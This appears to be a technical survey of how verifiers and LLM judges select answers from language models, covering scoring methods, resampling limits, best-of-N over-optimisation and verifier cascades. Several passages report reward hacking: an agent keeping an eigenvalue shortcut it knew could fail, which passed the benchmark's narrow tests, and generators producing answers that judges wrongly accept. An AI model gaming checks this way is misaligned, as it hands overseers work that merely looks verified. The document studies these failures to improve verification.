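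Trained step verifiers have not transferred well to new problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that they typically fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH and do worse than a general-purpose model prompted to criticise each step. Prompting also needs no training data, and much recent work builds on it.

### Combining weak verifiers

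A prompted verifier, often called an LLM judge, is a general model that is given a question and a candidate answer and told to assess the answer. Single judges and trained reward models make many mistakes, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 of them in a system called Weaver. When the scores were simply averaged, poor verifiers reduced the benefit of good ones. Weights chosen with full knowledge of the right answers gave up to 11.2 points more than the plain average, but it is hard to find good weights with very few labels.

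Weaver first turns every score into an accept or a reject and drops the least informative verifiers. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, and let verifier i have true-accept rate t_i and false-accept rate f_i. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, the covariance of their verdicts, which measures how much more often they accept together than chance would predict, is

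Cov_ij = p(1 − p) · (t_i − f_i) · (t_j − f_j)

With three verifiers this can be solved for each one:

(t_1 − f_1)² = Cov_12 · Cov_13 / [Cov_23 · p(1 − p)]

Suppose p is 0.5, Cov_12 is 0.06, Cov_13 is 0.03 and Cov_23 is 0.02. Then t_1 − f_1 is 0.6. If verifier 1 accepts 60% of all candidates, then t_1 is 0.9 and f_1 is 0.3, so it accepts 90% of the right candidates and 30% of the wrong ones. The method needs labels only to estimate p, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 1% of the questions, or about five to ten, for this. Weaver fits all pairs of verifiers together instead of solving for three verifiers at a time.

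The program then combines the verdicts on each candidate by multiplying odds, as in the earlier example with a single verifier. An acceptance from verifier 1 again multiplies the odds by 3, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), or 1/7. For a weak verifier with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the factors are 1.5 and 2/3. One rejection from verifier 1 therefore outweighs acceptances from four such weak verifiers. However, models often make the same mistakes, and this calculation counts the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy.

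Even so, Weaver worked well with models from 2024. Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers, and judges and reward models of up to 72 billion parameters scored them. This combination averaged 87.7% over several reasoning and mathematics tasks, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning. To avoid running dozens of verifiers on every candidate, the team trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the verifiers' combined score. This smaller model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

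### Why whole-number scores tie

An LLM judge usually scores a candidate with a whole number, such as 4 out of 5. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge gave both candidates the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks for agents. Each candidate is a complete run, with all the agent's commands and their results, and two runs can seem equally plausible on a first reading.

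Much of the information in the model's token probabilities disappears when the judge writes down the number. Suppose the model gives run A a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives run B 55% and 45%. The most likely score is 5 for both. The expected scores are 4.90 and 4.55, which puts A ahead. Kwok and colleagues read the probabilities and use this expectation:

R = Σ_g p(v_g) · φ(v_g)

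Here v_g is a possible score token, p(v_g) is the probability the model gives it, and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. The scale has 20 levels, written as letters so that each level is a single token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes the same point about yes-or-no verdicts, where the probability of "yes" ranks candidates that received the same verdict. The expected score is still only useful for ranking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which adapts the method to score one candidate at a time, cautions that the resulting score between 0 and 1 is not a calibrated probability that the candidate is right.

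One pair of runs shows what the expectation adds. The task was to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. Both agents produced a faster query. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. The other gave up waiting and took its reference output from a modified copy of the database, and its query failed the hidden test. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the runs 100 times:

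| Scoring method | Right run higher | Tie | Wrong run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The whole-number judge never scored the wrong run higher, but it usually gave both runs the same score. With ties broken at random, it would pick the right run about 56 times in 100, so 56 is the fair number to compare with 69 and 77. The probabilities do contain extra information here, but less than comparing 12 with 77 suggests.

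### Three ways to spend more on checking

Kwok and colleagues also found that reading 20 score tokens instead of one raised pairwise accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 73.1% to 77.5%. By the normal-curve calculation above, that would raise the chance of picking the one right answer among five from about 45% to 52%.

Averaging 16 repeated evaluations raised pairwise accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, though the gains shrank as the number of evaluations grew. Averaging K evaluations divides the variance of the random error by K but does not reduce any consistent bias.

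Splitting the question of whether a run is correct into three criteria also helped. The program checks separately whether the run meets the task's specification, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and the average of all three gave 78.3%.

These gains overlap, so finer scores probably add little once the program is averaging many evaluations. With 16 repeats, going from one score token to 20 raised the signal-to-noise ratio (the average lead of right runs divided by the lead's standard deviation) only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the leads follow a normal curve, that would raise pairwise accuracy from 78.1% to 78.8%.

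### Comparing candidates in a tournament

The verifier reads two runs at a time, which makes small differences easier to see. Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 candidates, so the number grows with N². Kwok and colleagues reduce it with a tournament:

1. The program arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any preference the model has for a position.
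2. The k candidates with the best results become pivots.
3. The program compares every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with each other.
4. It returns the candidate with the highest average result over its comparisons.

With N candidates and k pivots, the method needs at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. For 20 candidates and three pivots, the maximum is 74, but the number is slightly lower in practice because some pairs were already compared in the ring. For a fixed k, the number grows in proportion to Nk.

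Each comparison produces a probability instead of a win or loss. The program rescales R to lie between 0 and 1 and credits candidate i with 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j))) against candidate j. A clear win therefore earns more credit than a narrow one. Because the scores differ by at most 1, the credit stays between 0.27 and 0.73, which limits the effect of any single comparison.

On Terminal-Bench V2, a single attempt by a weaker agent solved 52.64% of tasks. Generating 20 runs per task and comparing every pair to select one raised this to 67.42%. Using one pivot achieved most of that gain, reaching 65.83% with a fifth of the comparisons. Nine pivots reached 67.13% with about three quarters of the comparisons.

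### How much of the possible gain did it capture?

For their main results, Kwok and colleagues used stronger generators and smaller pools. Their verifier throughout was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than any of the generators.

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | One attempt | Selected by verifier | Best possible selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 from GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
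| SWE-Bench Verified | 1 each from three models | 76.1% (average) | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The verifier captured 38% of the available improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench Verified. On the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, 3.4 points is about three tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, the best of the three generators, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone. Using the verifier added 1.4 points to that score, or seven of 500 issues.

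The improvement also occurs with other generators. In the first release of their method in April, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a rise from 81.8% to 86.4% on Terminal-Bench with runs from Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's maintainers have since dropped the tasks that agents had saturated, and it is now at version 4.0, so these scores are not comparable with current ones.

Gains were larger where single attempts failed more often. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, one attempt scored 71.5%, a judge scoring candidates one at a time reached 83.3%, and the tournament reached 90.0%. On HMMT, another competition, the scores were 52.0%, 63.5% and 73.3%. The tournament used twice as many verifier calls as the judge, and an earlier pairwise method with three times as many also scored 73.3% on HMMT.

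### A verifier that runs its own checks

A verifier that only reads the record of a run depends on what the agent recorded, however finely it scores. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that inspects the files an agent leaves behind and runs programs on them. It splits the work among six roles, each filled by a prompted model, and an ordinary program combines their findings, so no model can award a pass directly.

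One of the candidates they describe had to write a function that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and its eigenvector v, faster than a standard library does. The task states a test that the result must pass: A·v must equal λ·v to within a small tolerance. For 2 × 2 matrices with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the agent used a shortcut that computes λ from the quadratic formula and sets v = (b, λ − a). In exact arithmetic this is correct. The verifier handled the candidate as follows:

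1. Claims. One role turned the agent's record and final answer into a graph of separate claims, each linked to the claims it depends on. The last one is that the delivered function does what the task asks. This happens before any checks run, so their results can't influence the claims.
2. Required checks. A second role listed what must hold for the last claim to be true, including the stated test. It saw the task and some information about the starting files, but not the agent's account, so the agent could not narrow the goal to something easier. A critic then looked for a situation in which every check passes but the claim is false, or the reverse.
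3. Execution. A third role proposed a way to test the function and a fourth ran it. After 4,083 matrices it found a failure, at a matrix with a and b both about −5.4 × 10²³, c = −0.53 and d = 0.93. The true λ differs from a by about half a unit, but at this size neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 67 million apart. The computed λ is exactly a, and λ − a is zero. After scaling, v is (−1, 0), and the second entry of A·v is 0.53 where that of λ·v is 0.
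4. Audit. A last role reviews whether each check was adequate and ran as described, and can order it to run again. An independent calculation confirmed the eigenvalue, and the standard library passed the stated test on the same matrix, so the requirement was achievable.
5. Verdict. The combining program marked the candidate as refuted and saved the matrix, so that anyone can repeat the failure.

The other possible verdicts, from best to worst, are verified, supported, partial and unverified. A check that crashes or cannot run never counts in the candidate's favour.

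This candidate had passed Terminal-Bench's tests. The benchmark's correctness tests use one fixed random matrix of each size, and its speed test doesn't check the answers. The agent had seen a 2 × 2 failure in its own stress test but kept the shortcut. Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking, but it may just be a numerical bug that the agent neglected.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on recorded runs that LLM-as-a-Verifier had released, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and all five failed on three, so the choice of run could matter only on the other 36.

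| Selection method | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, best published configuration | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Best possible selection | 86 | 36 |

With the same model, Agent-as-a-Verifier, which runs checks, solved six more tasks than the scoring method. But token probabilities aren't available for that model, so the scoring method had to use whole numbers and lost its main advantage. The scoring method's best published configuration, which uses token probabilities from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comes within about two tasks of Agent-as-a-Verifier. The counting rule may also have helped Agent-as-a-Verifier. A task counts as solved if any run tied for first place passes, and a method with five possible verdicts will produce more ties than one with continuous scores.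 A program that has to return a single run would sometimes pick a failing one from the tied runs.

Sun and colleagues report that 77% of the scoring method's results on the mixed tasks fell between 0.45 and 0.55, which they treat as a weakness. Some of this clustering probably comes from the tournament formula, which keeps every credit between 0.27 and 0.73. Close scores can still put the answers in the right order.

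Agent-as-a-Verifier missed six mixed tasks, two for each of three reasons. In two, it accepted a failing run because it compared the result with data the agent itself had produced, such as a database the agent had repaired. In another two, it read the task too literally and rejected the only passing run, in one case because the run had imported a basic Python module that the task did not list. In the last two, the decisive checks could not run in the verifier's sandbox. Replacing the verifier's model with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra corrected some misjudgments of evidence on selected tasks, but both models made the first two kinds of mistake.

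The same checks can also run while an agent is still working, so that it can correct its answer. With these checks, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 11 of 12 public problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, up from eight. On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the true value by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical test to detect, but the verifier refuted it by analysis. The runs with checks took roughly ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not give the agent without checks the same amount of computation.

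### What each kind of verifier needs

A trained verifier needs labeled examples similar to the material it will check. When problems have known answers, a program can label hundreds of thousands of solutions. For open-ended work, someone has to judge the solutions, and even Weaver needs a few judged examples to estimate how often the generator is right.

The expected-score method needs no training, but it needs token probabilities, which many companies withhold. Kwok and colleagues name GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models whose public interfaces return only text, and other services may give probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. The team therefore had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. This gave a pairwise accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. However, this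 measure counts ties as failures, and 10.9% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties. Breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 80.4%, so a developer without token probabilities may lose very little accuracy by using whole-number scores and choosing at random among the top-scoring runs.

A verifier that runs checks needs an environment it can rebuild. Sun and colleagues had only recordings of the runs, so they repeated every command inside the benchmark's official container to recover the final files. This works for software tasks with fixed starting conditions but is much harder for tasks that depend on a live website or an action that cannot be repeated. Checking one run also took tens of minutes, compared with about three minutes for the run itself and seconds for a pairwise comparison.

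## How far can sampling go when the verifier makes mistakes?

A program can also use a verifier without ranking anything. It draws a candidate and returns it if the verifier accepts it, and otherwise draws another, up to N candidates. If the verifier rejects all N, the program returns nothing. With an exact checker, the chance of success climbs towards 100% on any question that the generator sometimes gets right. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, success levels off lower. The level follows from p, t and f:

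1. A candidate is right and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Its total chance of acceptance is q = tp + f(1 − p).
2. The program returns the k-th candidate if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 and accepts the next. The chance that this happens and the answer is right is (1 − q)^(k−1) · tp.
3. Adding these chances for k = 1 to N gives

success = (tp/q) · (1 − (1 − q)^N)

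The first factor, tp/q, is the precision of a single pass and doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. Success can therefore never exceed tp/q, the precision ceiling. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds if the program draws all N candidates first and returns a random accepted one.

Suppose p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Then tp = 0.27 and f(1 − p) = 0.07, so q = 0.34 and the ceiling is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. The table compares this verifier with one that accepts fewer wrong answers and with a strict one that also rejects half of the right answers.

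| Samples | t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | t = 0.9, f = 0.02 | t = 0.5, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With the first verifier, one sample gives a right answer 27% of the time, a wrong answer 7% of the time and no answer 66% of the time. With ten samples, the result is right 78% of the time, wrong 20% and empty 2%. Retrying replaces empty results with answers but doesn't change the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This limits the success rate, and a thousand more samples would raise it by only about a point.

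The odds at the ceiling are p/(1 − p) times t/f. Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.02 multiplies the odds by five, from about 3.9 to 19.3, whereas raising t from 0.9 to 1 only brings them to 4.3. But with a low t, it takes more samples to approach the ceiling. Compared with the first verifier, the strict one in the last column does much worse at five samples, equally well at ten and much better at twenty.

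How strict a verifier should be depends on how many attempts the program can make. Iyengar found this with a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, using a language model to estimate the probability that each patch was correct. With a single attempt, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct and the program had no replacement. The best plan was to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

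### Why the best number of attempts can be small

On a single question, precision doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Over a set of questions, it falls with more attempts, because the program soon finishes the easy questions and spends its later attempts on hard ones, where a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong.

Suppose half the questions have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.05, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 for all questions. The last two columns show the average value per question if a right answer is worth 1, an empty result is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth either −1 or −4.

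| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Precision | Value, wrong costs 1 | Value, wrong costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 5.3% | 89% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 52.0% | 9.4% | 85% | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 57.9% | 18.6% | 76% | 0.39 | −0.16 |
| No limit | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65% | 0.31 | −0.73 |

If wrong answers do no harm, more attempts are always better. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts is two, and if it does four times as much harm, the best number is one. This is true even if the attempts are free.

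Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how verifier mistakes limit repeated sampling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. They used each problem's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests, published later, to judge whether programs were correct. To find the best number of attempts, they drew 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model, shuffled the order 1,000 times and recorded the average value for every number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, it was zero. False accepts rose quickly with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, which could therefore use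 many more attempts when the penalty was low. They found no explanation for the difference.

They also found that programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. If only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are right, no amount of sampling will let it match a model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. For this reason, several of the models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

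The extended tests are also imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an inspection of MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Only about half of those programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems are ambiguous about unusual inputs. They expect this to affect weak and strong models equally, which would make the ceilings higher than they measured but leave the ranking of the models unchanged.

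### Stronger generators make more convincing mistakes

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The false-accept rate f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, was 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, it rose almost in step with accuracy. A strong model's mistakes probably affect only rare inputs, which a short test suite is likely to miss.

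The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. For example, with t = 1, suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong model 90%. Of 1,000 programs by the weak model, 100 are right and 13.5 are wrong but pass, so 12% of the passing programs are wrong. Of 1,000 by the strong model, 900 are right and 31 are wrong but pass, so only 3% of the passing programs are wrong.

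If a verifier gives scores, a developer can remove the rise in f by adjusting the passing threshold for each generator. This doesn't work for a pass-or-fail test suite, which has no threshold to adjust. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. But the larger model's right answers also scored higher. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, as chance would predict. This was one pair of generators on one benchmark, but it suggests that developers should reset the threshold whenever the generator changes.

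### How often do current verifiers make mistakes?

Gupta and Joshi collected the error rates in the next table, except those in the third row, which come from Iyengar. The last column shows the formula's result for each pair of rates when p = 0.3.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Ceiling at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares with the known answer, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 100% |
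| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 52% |
| One of eight LLM judges at random, MATH-500 | 50.7% | 6.9% | 44% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 93% |

The generators and materials differ between rows, so the rows can't be compared fairly, and artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The rows still show how misleading a single accuracy figure would be, since AceMath-7B-RM rejects far more right answers than the judges do but has a ceiling more than twice as high.

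The rule in the first row requires the correct answer, so it is useful for training and benchmarks but not for unsolved questions. Its mistakes are mostly about form, such as treating "0.5" and "1/2" as different. On general science questions, such rules accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

Test suites tend to err in the other direction, by accepting incorrect solutions. Gupta and Joshi ran an automated search on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks and, for 28.5% of them, found an incorrect patch that passed the official tests. Having a model write additional tests doesn't easily fix this, because 61.9% of the model-written repair tests in the same work were defective and rejected the correct patch.

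The average false-accept rate also hides large differences between questions. In Iyengar's data on programming contests, the public tests had a false-accept rate of zero for most problems and a high rate for a few. If f is 0 on 80% of questions and 0.5 on the rest, its average is 0.1, as in the first example, but the average ceiling is 89% instead of 79%. Nearly all of the remaining errors come from the 20% of questions with poor tests, so those are the questions where better tests would help.

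When a language model judges answers without a reference, the strength of the generator matters a great deal. Gupta and Joshi report one case in which the share of wrong answers that the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the generator improved, so f, the share it accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is right by only 1.2 with the stronger generator, compared with about 3 with the weaker one. The verifier also rejected 49% of right answers on difficult questions, compared with 0.6% on the easiest.

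Better verifier design can substantially reduce false-accept rates. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks* describes a Microsoft verifier for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its false-accept rate was close to zero, compared with over 45% for WebVoyager and over 22% for WebJudge, two earlier judges. It uses every screenshot from a run, scores criteria that do not overlap, and evaluates the agent's procedure separately from the outcome.

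### Errors in economics papers

Verifiers have improved fastest where errors are definite and a model can find them by careful reading. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models find known errors in papers that evaluate public policies, because their project had generated 1,000 such papers with AI, too many to check by hand. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

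The 99% detection rate applies to papers with one error each, and detection was worse in papers with several. It corresponds to a false-accept rate of about 1%, but it doesn't measure how many sound papers the model would pass. A verifier that objected to every paper would find 100% of the errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how often reported errors were real, but with an older model, Codex 5.5. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to decide which papers a person should read. The test covers only the kinds of error in the team's own catalogue, so it provides little evidence about how well the models detect other kinds.

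### Choosing between research proposals

Models do much worse when the quality of an answer is a matter of expert judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

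Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, the highest rate among the models, and the lowest rate was about 41%. Guessing would give 50%, and each result has a margin of about ten points, so only Fable 5 was clearly, though narrowly, above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A verifier at chance has t equal to f, so the ceiling is p. Using such a model to choose among a thousand sampled proposals would give a result no better than taking the first one.

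Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals were prompted by the same question. The human standard is also uncertain, since researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering.

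### Why the highest score can pick the worst answer

So far the program has treated all accepted answers alike. Best-of-N returns the one with the highest score, so its accuracy is limited by the precision at the top of the scale, which can be much higher or much lower than the average precision of the accepted answers. Iyengar tried both methods on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. The answer with the highest Weaver score was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for a random choice among answers that judges had accepted. On the science questions in GPQA, choosing by Weaver score gave about 43%, worse than the 46% to 49% from a single judge.

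*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how this goes wrong. A generator can give three answers:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature that the bad answer has in abundance. On ordinary samples the score works well, because it ranks the good answer above the mediocre one and the bad answer rarely appears. But best-of-N returns the bad answer whenever it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98^N:

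| Samples | Bad answer returned | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

True quality peaks at four samples and then falls far below that of a single sample, while the average score keeps rising. Someone watching only the score would think more sampling was helping. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and it can happen without anyone intending it. An answer can get a top score by being very good or by being overrated, and a larger search finds more of the overrated ones. Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers showed the same decline beyond about 400 candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots.

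*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but it doesn't happen with every flawed score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them perfectly. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour particular answers and whether the generator ever produces those answers.

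Generators do produce wrong answers that verifiers accept. Some LLM judges approve replies with no content at all, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi report average false-accept rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o on such replies. The eigenvalue shortcut that Sun and colleagues caught is a subtler case, because it was fast and failed only on inputs that the benchmark's tests did not cover. A program that sampled many solutions and returned the fastest one that passed the tests would favour such shortcuts.

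A verifier that runs its own checks can have the same weakness. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to find the fifth most relevant document in a collection. Sun and colleagues' verifier checked a wrong answer against the agent's own faulty ranking, scored it 0.9998, and placed it first among the five candidates.

### Selecting less aggressively

Most remedies sacrifice some of the benefit of picking the top-scoring answer to protect against overrated ones. One is to choose at random among the answers that score above a threshold. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0.5 admits the good and the bad answer, in their natural proportions of 49 to 2. Average quality then approaches 0.88 instead of 0.4 as the number of samples grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives a rule of this kind and proves that its performance does not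 decline with more samples. It also finds that ordinary best-of-N is as good as any method if N is well chosen, so the rule's main benefit is that developers don't have to find the right N.

A softer version of best-of-N gives every candidate some chance of being selected, with better chances for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports modest gains over taking the top score in the robot experiments with 75 candidates, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes over-optimisation to answers unlike those the reward model can judge reliably. With its more pessimistic selection rule, performance kept improving as N increased, whereas with ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell.

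A developer can also test for the decline directly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes grading a fixed pool of candidates and measuring how true quality changes with score rank. If quality drops among the highest-ranked candidates, a larger N will select more of them, so the program should use a smaller N. This test requires reliable grades for some of the answers, which are easy to get for arithmetic but hard to get for research proposals.

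## Does adding more checks keep raising reliability?

The false-accept rate limits how much resampling can improve reliability, so developers often try to lower it by checking each candidate answer several times. The program runs g checks in a row and returns the answer only if it passes them all. The checks can be repeated calls to one verifier or calls to different verifiers.

### When the checks make independent errors

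Suppose every check has the same t and f, and the checks err independently. A right answer then passes all g checks with probability t^g, a wrong one passes with probability f^g, and

odds after g checks = p/(1 − p) · (t/f)^g

Each added check multiplies the odds of correctness by the same factor, t/f. Aksu (2026) proves this rule in *Odds Law* and derives its consequences. The table applies the rule to p = 0.5, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, where each check triples the odds.

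| Checks | Precision | Yield of one attempt | Attempts per returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 45.0% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 90.0% | 40.5% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 36.5% | 2.6 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 29.5% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 99.998% | 17.4% | 5.7 |

Precision rises quickly, but yield falls because each check also rejects a tenth of the right answers that reach it. The program can recover the lost yield by generating new candidates, which is why the values in the last column increase.

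The number of checks needed to reach a target is the logarithm of the required increase in odds divided by the logarithm of t/f. In this example, seven checks bring the error rate below one in a thousand and 13 bring it below one in a million. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) describes a program built on this rule. In a simulation with assumed error rates and no language model, precision rose from 55% to 98% with two checks and to 99.9% with four, which matches a t/f of about 6.

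### When some wrong answers are harder to catch

A verifier may catch nearly every arithmetic error and still accept a plausible false step most of the time. Suppose it accepts half of the wrong answers with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.5. The average f is 0.3, so the first check passes 30% of the wrong answers. Five sixths of those that pass are answers the verifier accepts with probability 0.5, so the second check passes 43% of the wrong answers that reach it, and the third passes 48%.

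Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends the Odds Law to this situation by letting f vary from one wrong answer to another. If right answers always pass,

precision = p / (p + (1 − p) · E[f^g])

Here E[f^g] is the average of f^g over the generator's wrong answers. With two checks in the example above, it is (0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13, whereas the Odds Law uses 0.3² = 0.09. The two values are equal for one check, but for more than one, the Odds Law gives a higher precision unless f is the same for every wrong answer.

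The discrepancy depends on the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. This correlation equals the variance of f divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average f. It is 0 if all wrong answers are equally hard to catch and 1 if the verifier always accepts some of them and never accepts the rest. Han works through a case with p = 0.5, an average f of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, assuming that f follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1. The last column of the table also assumes a beta distribution.

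| Checks | Precision if errors were independent | Actual precision | Wrong answers reaching the last check that pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 98.2% | 86% |

The Odds Law predicts that after ten checks about one returned answer in 170,000 is wrong, but the actual figure is one in 56. The tenth check catches few errors because most wrong answers that reach it are ones the verifier tends to accept. Once there are many checks, doubling their number divides the error rate by only about three.

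Precision still approaches 100% here, because every wrong answer has some chance of rejection. It stops short if the verifier has a complete blind spot. If a share s of the generator's wrong answers always passes, E[f^g] can't fall below s, and

highest possible precision = p / (p + (1 − p) · s)

If half of the generator's answers are correct (p = 0.5) and one in ten wrong answers passes every check (s = 0.1), precision cannot exceed 0.5/0.55, or 0.91, however many checks are added. A better generator with p = 0.9 raises this limit to 0.989, even if s stays the same.

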